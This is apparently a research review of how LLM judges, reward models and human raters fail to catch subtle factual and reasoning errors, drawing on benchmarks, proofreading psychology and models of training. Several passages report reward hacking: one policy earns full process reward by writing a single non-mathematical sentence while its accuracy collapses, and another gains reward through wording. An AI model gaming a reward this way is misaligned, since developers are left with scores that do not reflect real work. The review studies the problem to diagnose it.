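The share depended heavily on the type of error. The explanation mentioned a mistake for 38 per cent of the unpenalised reasoning errors but only 8 per cent of the unpenalised factual errors. Even these figures may be too high, because GPT-3.5-Turbo looked for any reported mistake and not specifically the planted one. For factual errors, then, the judge's main problem seems to have been detection. (An explanation can leave out something the judge detected, so this isn't certain.)

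When asked to look only for invented content, the judge penalised fewer factual errors than before. However, in 111 of the 356 cases where the score stayed the same (31 per cent), its explanation mentioned a mistake, so it may have found those errors without lowering the score. A developer who trains on the score alone would lose this information.

### Scores as more of the answer becomes false

A good scorer should also deduct more as errors accumulate. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions that people had typed into Google and produced five versions of each answer, from a correct paraphrase to one with most of the important details wrong. Six open-weight judges with 4 to 70 billion parameters scored every version against a reference answer.

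A correlation of −1 would mean that scores fell in a straight line as false details increased. The judges' correlations were between −0.62 and −0.74. RAGAS, a tool that splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one against the reference, had a correlation of −0.87. Its average score fell from about 1 to about 0.2, which matches the share of facts that the edits left intact. Scores from one judge, Prometheus 2, changed much less, although its developers had trained it to grade answers against rubrics.

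However, a judge can do badly on this measure by weighing errors sensibly. One question is who the United States won its independence from. The first three corrupted answers give wrong dates and call the Fourth of July an unofficial event, but they still say the colonies had been under British rule, while the last one says Spanish rule. A judge that deducted little for the first three and a lot for the last would have a weaker correlation than one that counted false claims, yet its scores would be more useful to the person who asked. The experiments date from 2025 and didn't include models trained to reason at length, so they are weak evidence about current judges.

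### Formal proofs, where any error is fatal

Differences in severity complicate all of these comparisons. Formal mathematics reduces the problem, because a proof-checking program rejects a proof for any error. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 pairs of proofs written for the proof checker Lean. One proof in each pair is valid and the other has one of five kinds of fault, with 50 pairs for each kind.

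A judge had to choose the valid proof in both orders of presentation, so tossing a coin each time would succeed in 25 per cent of pairs. The table compares Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the test, with two models that developers had trained specifically to judge answers:

| Fault in the invalid proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | Selene-1-70B | CompassJudger-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code in place of a formal proof | 72% | 96% | 100% |
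| One small change to a valid proof | 46% | 44% | 28% |
| Comments that defend a wrong proof | 52% | 44% | 34% |
| Mistakes typical of language models | 50% | 18% | 12% |
| Long, elaborate but wrong proof | 60% | 20% | 2% |

This is some of the clearest evidence that the specialised judges catch conspicuous errors more easily than subtle ones. They almost always rejected Python code, which anyone familiar with Lean proofs would spot at once, but did far worse when the invalid proof looked right. With 50 pairs of each kind, the gap between 96 and 20 per cent is much too large to be due to chance.

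Claude Opus 4.5's results varied less than those of the specialised judges. It did worse than they did on the Python pairs and much better on the long wrong proofs. The Python code may compute the correct answer, so a model that concentrates on the mathematics could give it too much credit, but the study didn't test this. Most of the gaps between Opus 4.5's other four results are small enough to be due to chance.

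These results don't isolate the effect of visibility, because the five kinds of invalid proof came from different sources and differ in other ways too. A judge can prefer a long wrong proof because of its length. A proof with one small slip is also easier to repair than a Python program, even though Lean rejects both.

### Process reward models

Scoring every step should make it harder for a good overall impression to hide an error. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter process reward models for mathematics. The Skywork model estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so the researchers used its last estimate as the solution's score. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score.

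They edited solutions in ways that kept the reasoning intact, such as rephrasing them, and in ways that broke it. In one kind of edit, they changed the numbers in the question but not in the solution. In another, they inserted a false assumption into a step. In a third, they swapped the question for an unrelated one, so that a solution about a man walking to work might follow a question about the length of a rope. The table gives the average score drop on a scale from 0 to 1. It also gives *d<sub>a</sub>*, the version of *d′* for unequal spreads, calculated here with rephrasing as the control edit:

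| Edit | Qwen: score drop | Qwen: *d<sub>a</sub>* | Skywork: score drop | Skywork: *d<sub>a</sub>* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 0.01 | – | 0.02 | – |
| Different numbers in the question | 0.85 | 4.7 | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| False assumption in a step | 0.78 | 3.1 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Unrelated question | 0.32 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

Rephrasing hardly changed the scores, whereas paraphrasing had large effects on some single-score models in reWordBench. This result may slightly overstate the models' stability, because the researchers inspected by hand only the edits that changed the score by more than 0.5, and could then exclude them.

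Reactions to broken reasoning don't match how noticeable the faults would be to a reader. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question is probably the most obvious of the three faults, yet the Qwen model reacted to it much less than to the others. The model was trained to find wrong steps, and each step of the solution is still correct arithmetic. A false assumption inside a step is closer to a wrong step. The model usually took off nearly the whole score for a false assumption, but it missed many completely, and the averages don't show this split.

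The paper is inconsistent about the unrelated questions. According to its main text, the Skywork model reliably penalises them, with a typical drop of about 0.8, but the average drop in its summary table is only 0.20, so it's unclear which of the two models handles this fault better.

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small language model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a process reward model as the only reward. They summarise the outcome as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4 per cent. With a smaller Skywork model (1.5 billion parameters), the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent.

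To find out what earned this reward, they rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The policy had averaged 0.25 before training, so 43 per cent of the gain depended on wording. The rest survived rephrasing, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because length and general structure can survive rephrasing too. The 43 per cent figure applies only to this reward model.

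With the Qwen model as the reward, the policy learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The sentence contains no mathematics, so a scorer that only penalises wrong steps gives it no penalty. Text optimised to raise the reward could also make flawed solutions score highly, mainly with the smallest of the three reward models.

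### How much reasoning before scoring helps

None of the tests so far compares one judge with and without extended reasoning. JudgeBench, which Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, built from difficult questions with known answers, comes closer. It has 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, and GPT-4o wrote both, so the two usually have a similar style. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o, of the reasoning model o3-mini at two levels of effort, and of the best single-score reward model in the study:

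| Scorer | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Programming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 83.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |

Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high improved its accuracy by 20 percentage points on reasoning puzzles and 17 on programming, but by less than 5 on knowledge questions. This makes sense because a puzzle's text contains everything needed to check the answer, so a judge with more time can check more thoroughly. More time doesn't supply facts the judge never learned, such as which enzyme a drug blocks.

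Current judges are much better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which compares judges with faster models that give a verdict without reasoning, reports 94.4 per cent for Claude Opus on JudgeBench. If that test used all 350 pairs, Opus got about 20 wrong. Even if all 20 were knowledge questions, Opus would still have been right on about 87 per cent of the knowledge questions, far above the 2025 results. Some of the improvement could come from the benchmark having been public for a long time. In another of the paper's tests, with sixteen responses per prompt, GPT-5.6 was right 91.2 per cent of the time with reasoning and 74.4 per cent without. This is the most direct evidence that reasoning itself helps, because the underlying model is the same.

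Style still has some influence on recent models. On RM-Bench, GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy when the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one, and most of the faster models lost 15 to 33 points.

The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on the model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that more effort helped the open model GPT-OSS-120B a lot but Gemini hardly at all. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.855 out of 1 on deciding whether a proof should pass, and GPT-OSS-120B did about as well at roughly a hundredth of the cost. The expensive judges ranked proofs more like human graders did, with a correlation of 0.715 for Opus and 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges. Deciding whether a proof contains a serious error may therefore be easier than deciding how much to deduct for it.

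### Missing knowledge

Judges tend to miss errors on questions they couldn't have answered themselves. Tan and colleagues had four models both solve the JudgeBench questions and judge the answers, and three of the four had accuracies within about two percentage points on the two tasks. GPT-4o, for example, solved 54.6 per cent of the questions and judged 56.6 per cent of the pairs correctly. The KUDGE results fit this pattern, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified almost none of the one-word errors in its Korean answers.

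But being able to solve a problem isn't enough to judge answers to it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1 per cent of the programming questions but judged only 64.3 per cent of the pairs of answers to them correctly. In FormalRewardBench, models trained to write Lean proofs were the worst at judging them. When shown each pair of proofs in both orders, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose the valid proof both times in only 9.4 per cent of cases, largely because it picked whichever proof came first. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that such models learn from correct proofs and get little training in finding mistakes.

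Tests with planted errors may also overstate how well judges detect natural ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, one judge scored 0.939 on wrong statements constructed by the researchers and 0.827 on errors curated by physicians. RewardBench 2 shows a gap in the same direction between induced and natural errors.

### Omissions

To catch an omission, a judge has to work out what should have been there. In the FBI benchmark, GPT-4-Turbo left the score unchanged for 64 per cent of the answers that had lost an important fact. Even when it had the original answer as a reference, it gave full marks to 52 per cent of these answers, but to none of the answers containing a reversed fact.

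Some newer judges also have trouble with small omissions. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested three judges on chains of reasoning with steps deleted. When only a few steps were missing, DeepSeek-V3.1's completeness scores had almost no relation to how much had been deleted. The same model detected the largest share of planted logical errors, but it also reported errors in 29.6 per cent of the unaltered chains. Once the researchers took false alarms into account, o4-mini was the better judge.

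An audit of climate-policy research shows one way omissions can go undetected. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGUS, a system for checking studies that compare changes in places with and without a policy. These studies assume, for example, that both groups of places would have followed similar trends without the policy. For each of eleven assumptions and design requirements, ARGUS searches the study for relevant passages, and GPT-4o then judges whether the evidence is adequate.

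The researchers made 33 faulty versions of one short, invented study. Over three runs, ARGUS caught between 86 and 91 per cent of the 22 versions in which they rewrote a passage to describe a flawed method. It caught only 5 (45 per cent) of the 11 versions in which they deleted the evidence. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for omissions runs from 21 to 72 per cent.

ARGUS answered "unknown" for all six omissions it missed. Its search had found no relevant passage, so GPT-4o never assessed the evidence. When the researchers bypassed the search and told GPT-4o that there was no evidence on the point, it flagged all 11 omissions. The weakness was therefore in the search step. GPT-4o also had a list of what a good study should report, which a judge simply asked to rate an answer doesn't have.

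Treating every "unknown" as an omission wouldn't work either. On five real economics papers, ARGUS answered "unknown" 22 times, and in 19 of those cases two human annotators had both found relevant evidence in the paper. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, didn't solve the problem. With it, the system caught 30 of the 33 faults but also raised concerns about nine of the eleven points in the unaltered study. Some of those concerns may have been reasonable, since a short invented study can't give much evidence for anything.

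### Errors spread across a long text

Some errors appear only when sentences are read together. A story can describe events in an impossible order, or a proof can use an assumption that an earlier step ruled out. When an edit disrupted the chronological or logical order of an FBI answer, GPT-4-Turbo left the score unchanged in 75 per cent of cases. With the original as a reference, it still gave full marks to 66 per cent of these answers, the worst result for any long-form flaw. The words in such an answer can all match the reference, so checking one fact at a time won't reveal the problem.

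The long proofs in FormalRewardBench pose a similar difficulty, because the judge has to keep track of what each step has established. Even if it detects an error, it may not locate it. In *C2-Faith*, DeepSeek-V3.1 was best at detecting an error in a single step, but o4-mini was best at locating the error in a complete chain, and the judges tended to pick a step before the actual error. A process reward model that made the same mistake would penalise a correct step and could leave the incorrect one unpenalised.

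Most planted-error tests avoid this difficulty by putting one error in each text. The clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* were missing about 1.1 facts each in the benchmark and 2.0 in real use. On real notes, the judge flagged more of the true omissions but also raised many more false alarms, so its benchmark results didn't predict its behavior in practice.

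## How people miss errors and pass the gap on to reward models

Some reward models and judges miss errors that are hard to see, and one possible reason is that they learned from people who missed them too. A rater who overlooks a wrong fact can't mark an answer down for it, so the preference label doesn't reflect the error. Psychologists studied how people overlook errors decades before reward models existed, and their experiments help predict which errors raters will miss.

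### Wrong words that fit

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", although the biblical story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) tested it on 914 people in four experiments. Each person answered 40 multiple-choice trivia questions, half of which contained a wrong name or term. Every question included an option to reject it as unanswerable.

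In the first experiment, students answered 49 per cent of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong. In the second, participants also took a test of the relevant facts, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the Ark. Even when they knew the right name, they missed the wrong one 52 per cent of the time, so ignorance doesn't explain the errors.

The students in the first experiment correctly rejected 39 per cent of the faulty questions and wrongly rejected 11 per cent of the sound ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.0 and a *c* of about 0.8. So they could tell the two apart to some extent, but needed a lot of evidence before rejecting a question. In the last two experiments, some students gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. These students fell for 39 per cent of the faulty questions, compared with 45 per cent for students with no money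 at stake. But *d′* was about 1.1 in both groups, because the paid students switched to "don't know" more often than they rejected the question.

The illusion depends on how well the wrong word fits. In the original experiments from 1981, which Speckmann and Unkelbach review, it disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses. Both names are equally wrong and harmless, so this is a clean comparison between a subtle and a conspicuous factual error. The task also matters, as people fell for the wrong name 52 per cent of the time when answering questions, but only 27 per cent when the name came first in a statement they had to judge true or false.

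Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, tested whether people could get better at detecting these errors. In one experiment, participants who only had to look for faulty questions flagged 62 per cent of them, compared with 40 per cent for those who also had to answer. However, they also flagged more of the sound questions (11 per cent against 5 per cent), and they were not significantly better at telling faulty questions from sound ones. Printing the critical word in capitals, as in "MOSES", did make people slightly better at telling them apart, but they still answered 25 per cent of the faulty questions as if they were sound, down from 34 per cent without capitals.

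Their explanation is that people compare a sentence with what they remember only until the match is good enough. Moses is close enough to Noah because both are biblical figures, but a modern politician isn't. The word "entanglement" in the Schrödinger's cat example is the same kind of error because it is a quantum physics term in a sentence about quantum physics, so a rater who knows the difference could still miss it.

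### Spelling and meaning

Proofreading experiments compare surface flaws with errors of meaning more directly. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave 48 adults four passages of about 350 words. Each passage contained eight spelling errors, eight grammatical errors and eight errors of meaning, such as a sentence saying that glaciers move because snow is "never" building up. Participants knew there were errors to find and had seven minutes per passage. When the errors were not marked, they found and corrected 76 per cent of the spelling errors, 63 per cent of the grammatical errors and 39 per cent of the errors of meaning.

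In half of the passages, bold italics marked the errors. Participants failed to correct only 7 per cent of the marked errors but overlooked 39 per cent of the unmarked ones. Marking helped most with errors of meaning, raising the success rate by 37 percentage points, compared with 16 for spelling errors. So participants mainly struggled to notice errors rather than to fix them. Shafto doesn't report how often participants flagged correct words as wrong, so we can't tell whether they were less sensitive to errors of meaning or needed more evidence before flagging one.

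Spelling errors aren't always conspicuous, though. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, a study of Danish texts, readers detected between 21 and 43 per cent of four common types of misspelling, most of which sound similar to the correct word. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* reports much higher rates, between 81 and 85 per cent, but context still mattered. Proofreaders caught "systim" 91 per cent of the time after "cosmos" and 87 per cent of the time after "solar", where they would expect "system". A tester who uses misspellings as the conspicuous errors should therefore check that readers notice them.

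### Rare errors

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this with visual searches like the ones airport screeners do, and later studies found that miss rates could rise from 10 per cent to 30 to 40 per cent just because targets became less common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an extreme case, a baggage-screening game in which players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

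*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations (measured across participants), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't change reliably. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so 1.8 may be an overestimate.

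Researchers disagree about what causes the misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people had often noticed the target but responded too hastily, while Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame lapses of attention. A hasty click and a missed error can both produce a wrong preference label, but a chance to correct the label would help only a rater who had noticed the error.

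A higher criterion increases misses most for subtle errors. Suppose a rater's *d′* is 3 for conspicuous errors and 1 for subtle ones, and the criterion is one standard deviation above the mean of the evidence from correct text. The rater misses 2 per cent of the conspicuous errors and 50 per cent of the subtle ones. If the criterion rises by half a standard deviation, the rater misses 7 per cent of the conspicuous errors and 69 per cent of the subtle ones.

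As language models make fewer mistakes, raters may therefore miss a larger share of those that remain. But these experiments used pictures, and the shift was larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Raters who don't get such feedback may be less affected.

### What raters notice and what they reward

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is the best-known study of how this affects ratings of language models. Crowdworkers checked 900 answers, most of them from four language models, for ten types of error. A separate group rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating.

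Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the prompt lowered it much less. Raters also agreed more about refusals than about factual errors (0.94 versus 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement).

This looks like harsher punishment of the conspicuous flaw, but a refusal may also be worse for the user than an answer with one wrong fact. The study also can't show whether typos are penalised more heavily than factual errors, because spelling and grammar errors occurred in only about 1 per cent of the answers, too few for the regression to estimate their effect.

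The raters had little time to check facts. They earned £0.30 for rating the overall quality of two answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater must have spent under 90 seconds on each pair. The crowdworkers who looked for errors earned twice as much per pair and were told to use Wikipedia or Google, but they had to check for all ten types of error.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write either assertively or cautiously. They then checked a sample of the answers themselves, as experts. These are the shares of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

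| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Experts | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Crowdworkers reported errors in 2.2 per cent of assertive answers, while experts found them in 24.6 per cent. Crowdworkers reported fewer errors in the assertive answers than in any others, although the assertive answers contained at least as many. The experts found only about 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The experts also knew the hypothesis, which could have influenced their judgements. Still, neither problem is likely to explain such a large gap between crowdworkers and experts.

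Assertive answers also got higher overall quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. The cause could run either way, since people may perceive good answers as more assertive.

Instructions can change what raters take into account. The crowdworkers who checked for errors also gave overall ratings, and almost every type of error correlated more strongly with their ratings than with those of the group that had no checklist. Raters therefore gave factual errors little weight partly because of how the researchers asked for the ratings. The study is three years old, and the answers came from models such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, so its error rates don't apply to current models.

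### From missed errors to score gaps

A simple model shows how missed errors could become small penalties. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with an equally good one that contains an error. A share *p* of them notice the error, and 95 per cent of those prefer the correct answer. The rest choose at random. The correct answer then wins with probability

$$P = 0.95p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.45p$$

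A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these labels perfectly learns a score gap of log(*P*/(1 − *P*)). If 90 per cent of raters notice the error, the correct answer wins 90.5 per cent of the time and the gap is 2.25. If only 10 per cent notice, it wins 54.5 per cent of the time and the gap is 0.18. The penalty for the conspicuous error is more than twelve times as large, even if both errors are equally severe and every rater who notices either one reacts the same way.

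Raters who miss an error may not choose at random, however. If the wrong answer sounds more confident, they may prefer it. The table shows what happens if 60 per cent of them do:

| Raters who notice the error | Score gap if the others guess | Score gap if 60% of the others prefer the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.25 | 2.14 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.18 | −0.18 |

The preference for confidence hardly affects the penalty for a conspicuous error, but it turns the small penalty for a subtle one into a reward. This happens when fewer than about 18 per cent of raters notice the error.

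Real detection rates could be that low. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworker figures are majority votes among four raters, which hide some individual detections. Individual detection rates of about 18 per cent for assertive answers and 55 per cent for cautious ones would produce the ratios in the earlier table, assuming that raters worked independently, all errors were equally easy to notice and there were no false alarms. If raters who missed the error guessed at random, the score gaps would be 0.33 for assertive answers and 1.09 for cautious ones, so the same kind of error would lower the score about three times as much in a cautious answer.

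Adding raters doesn't remove the difference between the two penalties. If five independent raters vote on each pair and the dataset keeps only the majority's choice, the penalty for the conspicuous error rises from 2.25 to about 4.9, and the penalty for the subtle error rises from 0.18 to about 0.34.

The derivation also applies to harmless flaws that raters notice but don't care about much. Suppose 90 per cent notice a misspelling, but only 60 per cent of those prefer the version without it. The clean version wins 59 per cent of the time, which gives a gap of 0.36. This penalty is small, but nearly twice the penalty for a dangerous error that only 10 per cent of raters notice.

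The same reasoning applies when a language model supplies the labels, but *p* is then the share of errors that the model detects, and it may miss different errors than people do. In the FBI benchmark, GPT-4-Turbo changed its score for 54 per cent of reversed facts and only 20 per cent of misspellings. If it had detected the error each time it changed the score, a reward model trained on its labels would learn a gap of about 1.06 for a reversed fact and 0.36 for a misspelling. This could help explain why, in the RewardBench 2 experiments, reward models trained on pairs labelled by GPT-4o showed almost no difference between off-topic answers and factual errors. The two training collections also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

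### Other explanations

Even if the derivation is right about the labels, a reward model may not reproduce them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two small reward models from OpenAssistant. Both had been trained on other preference data, and one had also been trained on the human judgements in HH-RLHF. The extra training raised agreement with the HH-RLHF labels from 57 to 74 per cent. On the remaining 26 per cent of pairs, the model still scored the answer that people had rejected higher, even though it had been trained on those labels.

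Some of the disagreements may come from bad labels. When GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same pairs, it agreed with the human labels on 86 per cent of the pairs where both reward models also agreed with them, but on only 34 per cent of the pairs where both models disagreed with them. After training on human labels, the model's estimated reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points, while its estimated reward for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. HH-RLHF doesn't focus on factual accuracy, so these results are only weak evidence about subtle factual errors.

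A reward model may also fail to penalise an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge, as may have happened with the Korean answers in KUDGE. Perfect labels on other topics wouldn't teach it the missing fact. If adding the fact to the prompt increases the penalty, missing knowledge is a more likely cause than inattentive raters.

Tokenisation, how a language model splits text into words and pieces of words, could also matter. A misspelling can break a familiar word into unusual pieces, while a wrong name may only replace one common piece with another. The misspelling would then change the model's input much more, even if no rater had ever objected to it. In reWordBench, look-alike characters did more damage than visible typing errors, which raters' attention can't explain. But that result doesn't show that tokenisation makes models penalise ordinary misspellings more than wrong facts.

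The training pairs are another possible cause, even if raters notice every error. Two answers in a preference dataset usually differ in many ways, such as length, structure and tone. If raters chose the accurate answer and it was also longer, a reward model can fit the label by rewarding length, without learning anything about the fact. It would need pairs that differ only in the fact to learn which difference mattered.

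These explanations can all be true at once. Raters who miss subtle errors make the labels less informative, and a reward model that has little knowledge and is trained on few near-identical pairs may lose most of the remaining information. Hosking and colleagues didn't train a reward model on their ratings, so their results support only the point about raters.

### Finding where the gap first appears

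A tester can find out which explanation applies by measuring how the same set of mutants and control edits affects raters' judgments, the labels and the reward model's scores. The mutants should include pairs of subtle and conspicuous errors that experts consider equally severe.

The first measurement is how many raters notice each error. The raters should have the same pay, instructions and time limit as the people who produced the training labels. Careful volunteers would notice more errors and make the labels look better than they are. Raters also need to see control edits, so that the tester can count false alarms.

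The next step is to measure how much the errors affect preferences. Asking raters to choose between an answer and its mutant would be a mistake, because two nearly identical texts draw attention to the word that differs. Instead, one group can compare the original with a third answer of similar quality, and another group can compare the mutant with that same third answer. If the original wins a share *P<sub>o</sub>* of its comparisons and the mutant a share *P<sub>m</sub>*, the score gap implied by the labels is

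$$g = \log\frac{P_o}{1-P_o} - \log\frac{P_m}{1-P_m}$$

The third answer's score cancels out. Small gaps take many ratings to detect. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.18 requires about 1,900 comparisons for the originals and another 1,900 for the mutants, so the tester will have to pool many subtle errors.

Finally, the tester scores the same texts with the reward model. Since models use different scales, it's better to compare ratios than points. If the labels imply a penalty twelve times as large for conspicuous errors as for subtle ones, and the model's score drops have a similar ratio, the model is probably reproducing the labels. If the labels imply similar penalties but the model's score drops differ widely, the gap arose in the model.

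| Where the gap first appears | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Raters notice fewer subtle errors | Limited attention, time or knowledge | Show raters where the error is and see whether they recognise it |
| Raters notice both kinds equally, but their preferences react less to subtle errors | Raters consider the subtle errors less important | Ask those who found the error why they chose as they did |
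| Preferences react equally, but the model's scores don't | Missing knowledge, tokenisation or unsuitable training pairs | Add the fact to the prompt, try look-alike characters and retrain with near-identical pairs |

More than one row can apply, because a reward model may be trained on labels that already underweight subtle errors and then underweight them further. Comparing the ratio in the labels with the ratio in the scores shows how much each stage adds.

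The diagnosis can be more informative if the mutants include two kinds of error. Some should contain errors that people tend to miss but the model has the information to detect, such as putting Moses on the Ark. Others should contain errors that raters notice but the model may lack the information to detect, such as a mistake about a local custom. The labels are the more likely cause if scores drop more for the errors raters notice, and missing information is more likely if they drop more for the errors the model has the information to detect.

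A language model may itself treat "Moses" as close enough to "Noah", because the two names occur in similar texts. A smaller score drop for Moses than for Nixon would then be easy to mistake for something the reward model had learned from raters. The before-and-after comparison that Revel and colleagues used can help identify this mistake. If the difference was already there before the model trained on the labels in question, those labels didn't create it.

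Testers should also include errors that nobody planted for this purpose. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides long answers on medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban, with errors that experts have marked. Testers can use these to check whether raters and models find the actual mistake rather than just rejecting the answer. The errors aren't a random sample, because the researchers chose some examples for their difficulty and had models introduce flaws into others.

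When the training pairs are available, a tester can test more directly whether raters' mistakes cause the gap. Experts check the facts in a sample of the pairs and relabel them. The tester then trains two reward models from the same starting point, one on the original labels and one on the experts'. The texts, tokenisation and initial knowledge are the same for both models. If the model trained on the experts' labels penalises subtle errors much more, the original labels were at least part of the cause. If it doesn't, better labels alone won't fix the problem for that model and those pairs.

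## What training does with errors the reward misses

Training with a reward model that misses subtle errors can still improve a policy by removing conspicuous ones. The remaining errors are then mostly the kind the reward model can't detect. The harm depends on whether training only leaves those errors in place or rewards them.

### How filtering changes the mix of errors

Take the invented reward model from the worked example, with a *d′* of 3.0 for conspicuous errors and 0.5 for subtle ones. Suppose 60 per cent of a policy's answers are clean, 20 per cent contain a conspicuous error and 20 per cent contain a subtle one. The developer discards every answer that scores more than 0.6 points below the average clean answer and trains the policy on the rest. The hit and false-alarm rates from that example give the pass rates:

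| | Clean | Conspicuous error | Subtle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before filtering | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Pass rate | 93% | 7% | 84% |
| Share after filtering | 75.5% | 1.8% | 22.7% |

Each final share is the starting share times the pass rate, divided by the overall pass rate of 74 per cent. Filtering reduces the share of answers that contain an error from 40 per cent to 24.5 per cent, but subtle errors rise from half of all errors to 93 per cent. A reviewer as good as the filter at catching each kind of error would catch 55 per cent of the errors before filtering and 22 per cent afterwards.

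Part of this result depends on the starting mix. A kind of answer becomes more common only if it passes the filter more often than average, and the average pass rate here is low because the filter removes so many conspicuous errors. If the policy had started with 75 per cent clean answers, 5 per cent conspicuous errors and 20 per cent subtle ones, subtle errors would have fallen to 19.3 per cent of all answers. Their share of all errors still rises whenever they pass more often than conspicuous ones.

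The example also assumes that clean answers differ in score only by the noise from harmless edits. Real answers differ in length, style and quality too. If these differences tripled the spread of scores, the filter would let through many more conspicuous errors, and subtle ones would make up 67 per cent of the remaining errors instead of 93 per cent.

If the policy learns to reproduce the filtered mix exactly and the developer filters its answers again, the share of subtle errors falls to 21.3 per cent, because clean answers pass slightly more often. It takes about seven rounds to halve the number of subtle errors per clean answer. A filter that couldn't detect subtle errors at all would leave one subtly wrong answer for every three clean ones, however often the developer used it. If the pass rates were reversed, at 84 per cent for clean answers and 93 per cent for subtly wrong ones, the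 subtly wrong answers would outnumber the clean ones after 11 rounds.

### How reinforcement learning differs

Filtering chooses among answers the policy already writes. Reinforcement learning changes the policy after each batch, so a way of writing that is rare at first can become common if it earns more reward. Developers often add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting policy π<sub>0</sub>. The policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

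$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A smaller β allows more optimisation. Starting from the same 60–20–20 mix, with conspicuous errors costing 1.2 points, the share of answers with a subtle error ends up as follows:

| Net effect of a subtle error on the score | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 17.8% | 4.3% |
| 0 | 24.4% | 25.0% |
| +0.1 | 28.3% | 47.5% |

Even a small penalty removes most subtle errors if optimisation goes far enough and the policy can avoid them. A small bonus for these errors makes them more common. The formula describes an ideal end point, but a real policy learns only from the answers it samples.

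A bonus for polish isn't enough to produce the result in the bottom row, because a policy can polish correct answers too. Errors also have to make the bonus easier to earn, as when an invented quotation supports a claim better than any real one. Policies do earn reward in ways that have little to do with substance. In Tiwari and colleagues' training experiment, 43 per cent of the gain in reward depended on wording.

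In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums with decimals, using a checker whose mistakes they controlled. When the checker gave wrong verdicts at random, the models learned more slowly but reached a similar accuracy. The researchers then made it accept answers close to the correct sum, which is roughly the arithmetic equivalent of a subtle error. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer. Since nearly all answers then earned full reward, the model had little left to learn from, and its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with a perfect checker.

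The checker's initial error rate didn't predict how much it would harm the trained models. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the correct sum, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the trained models were worse. One-sided errors probably push the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

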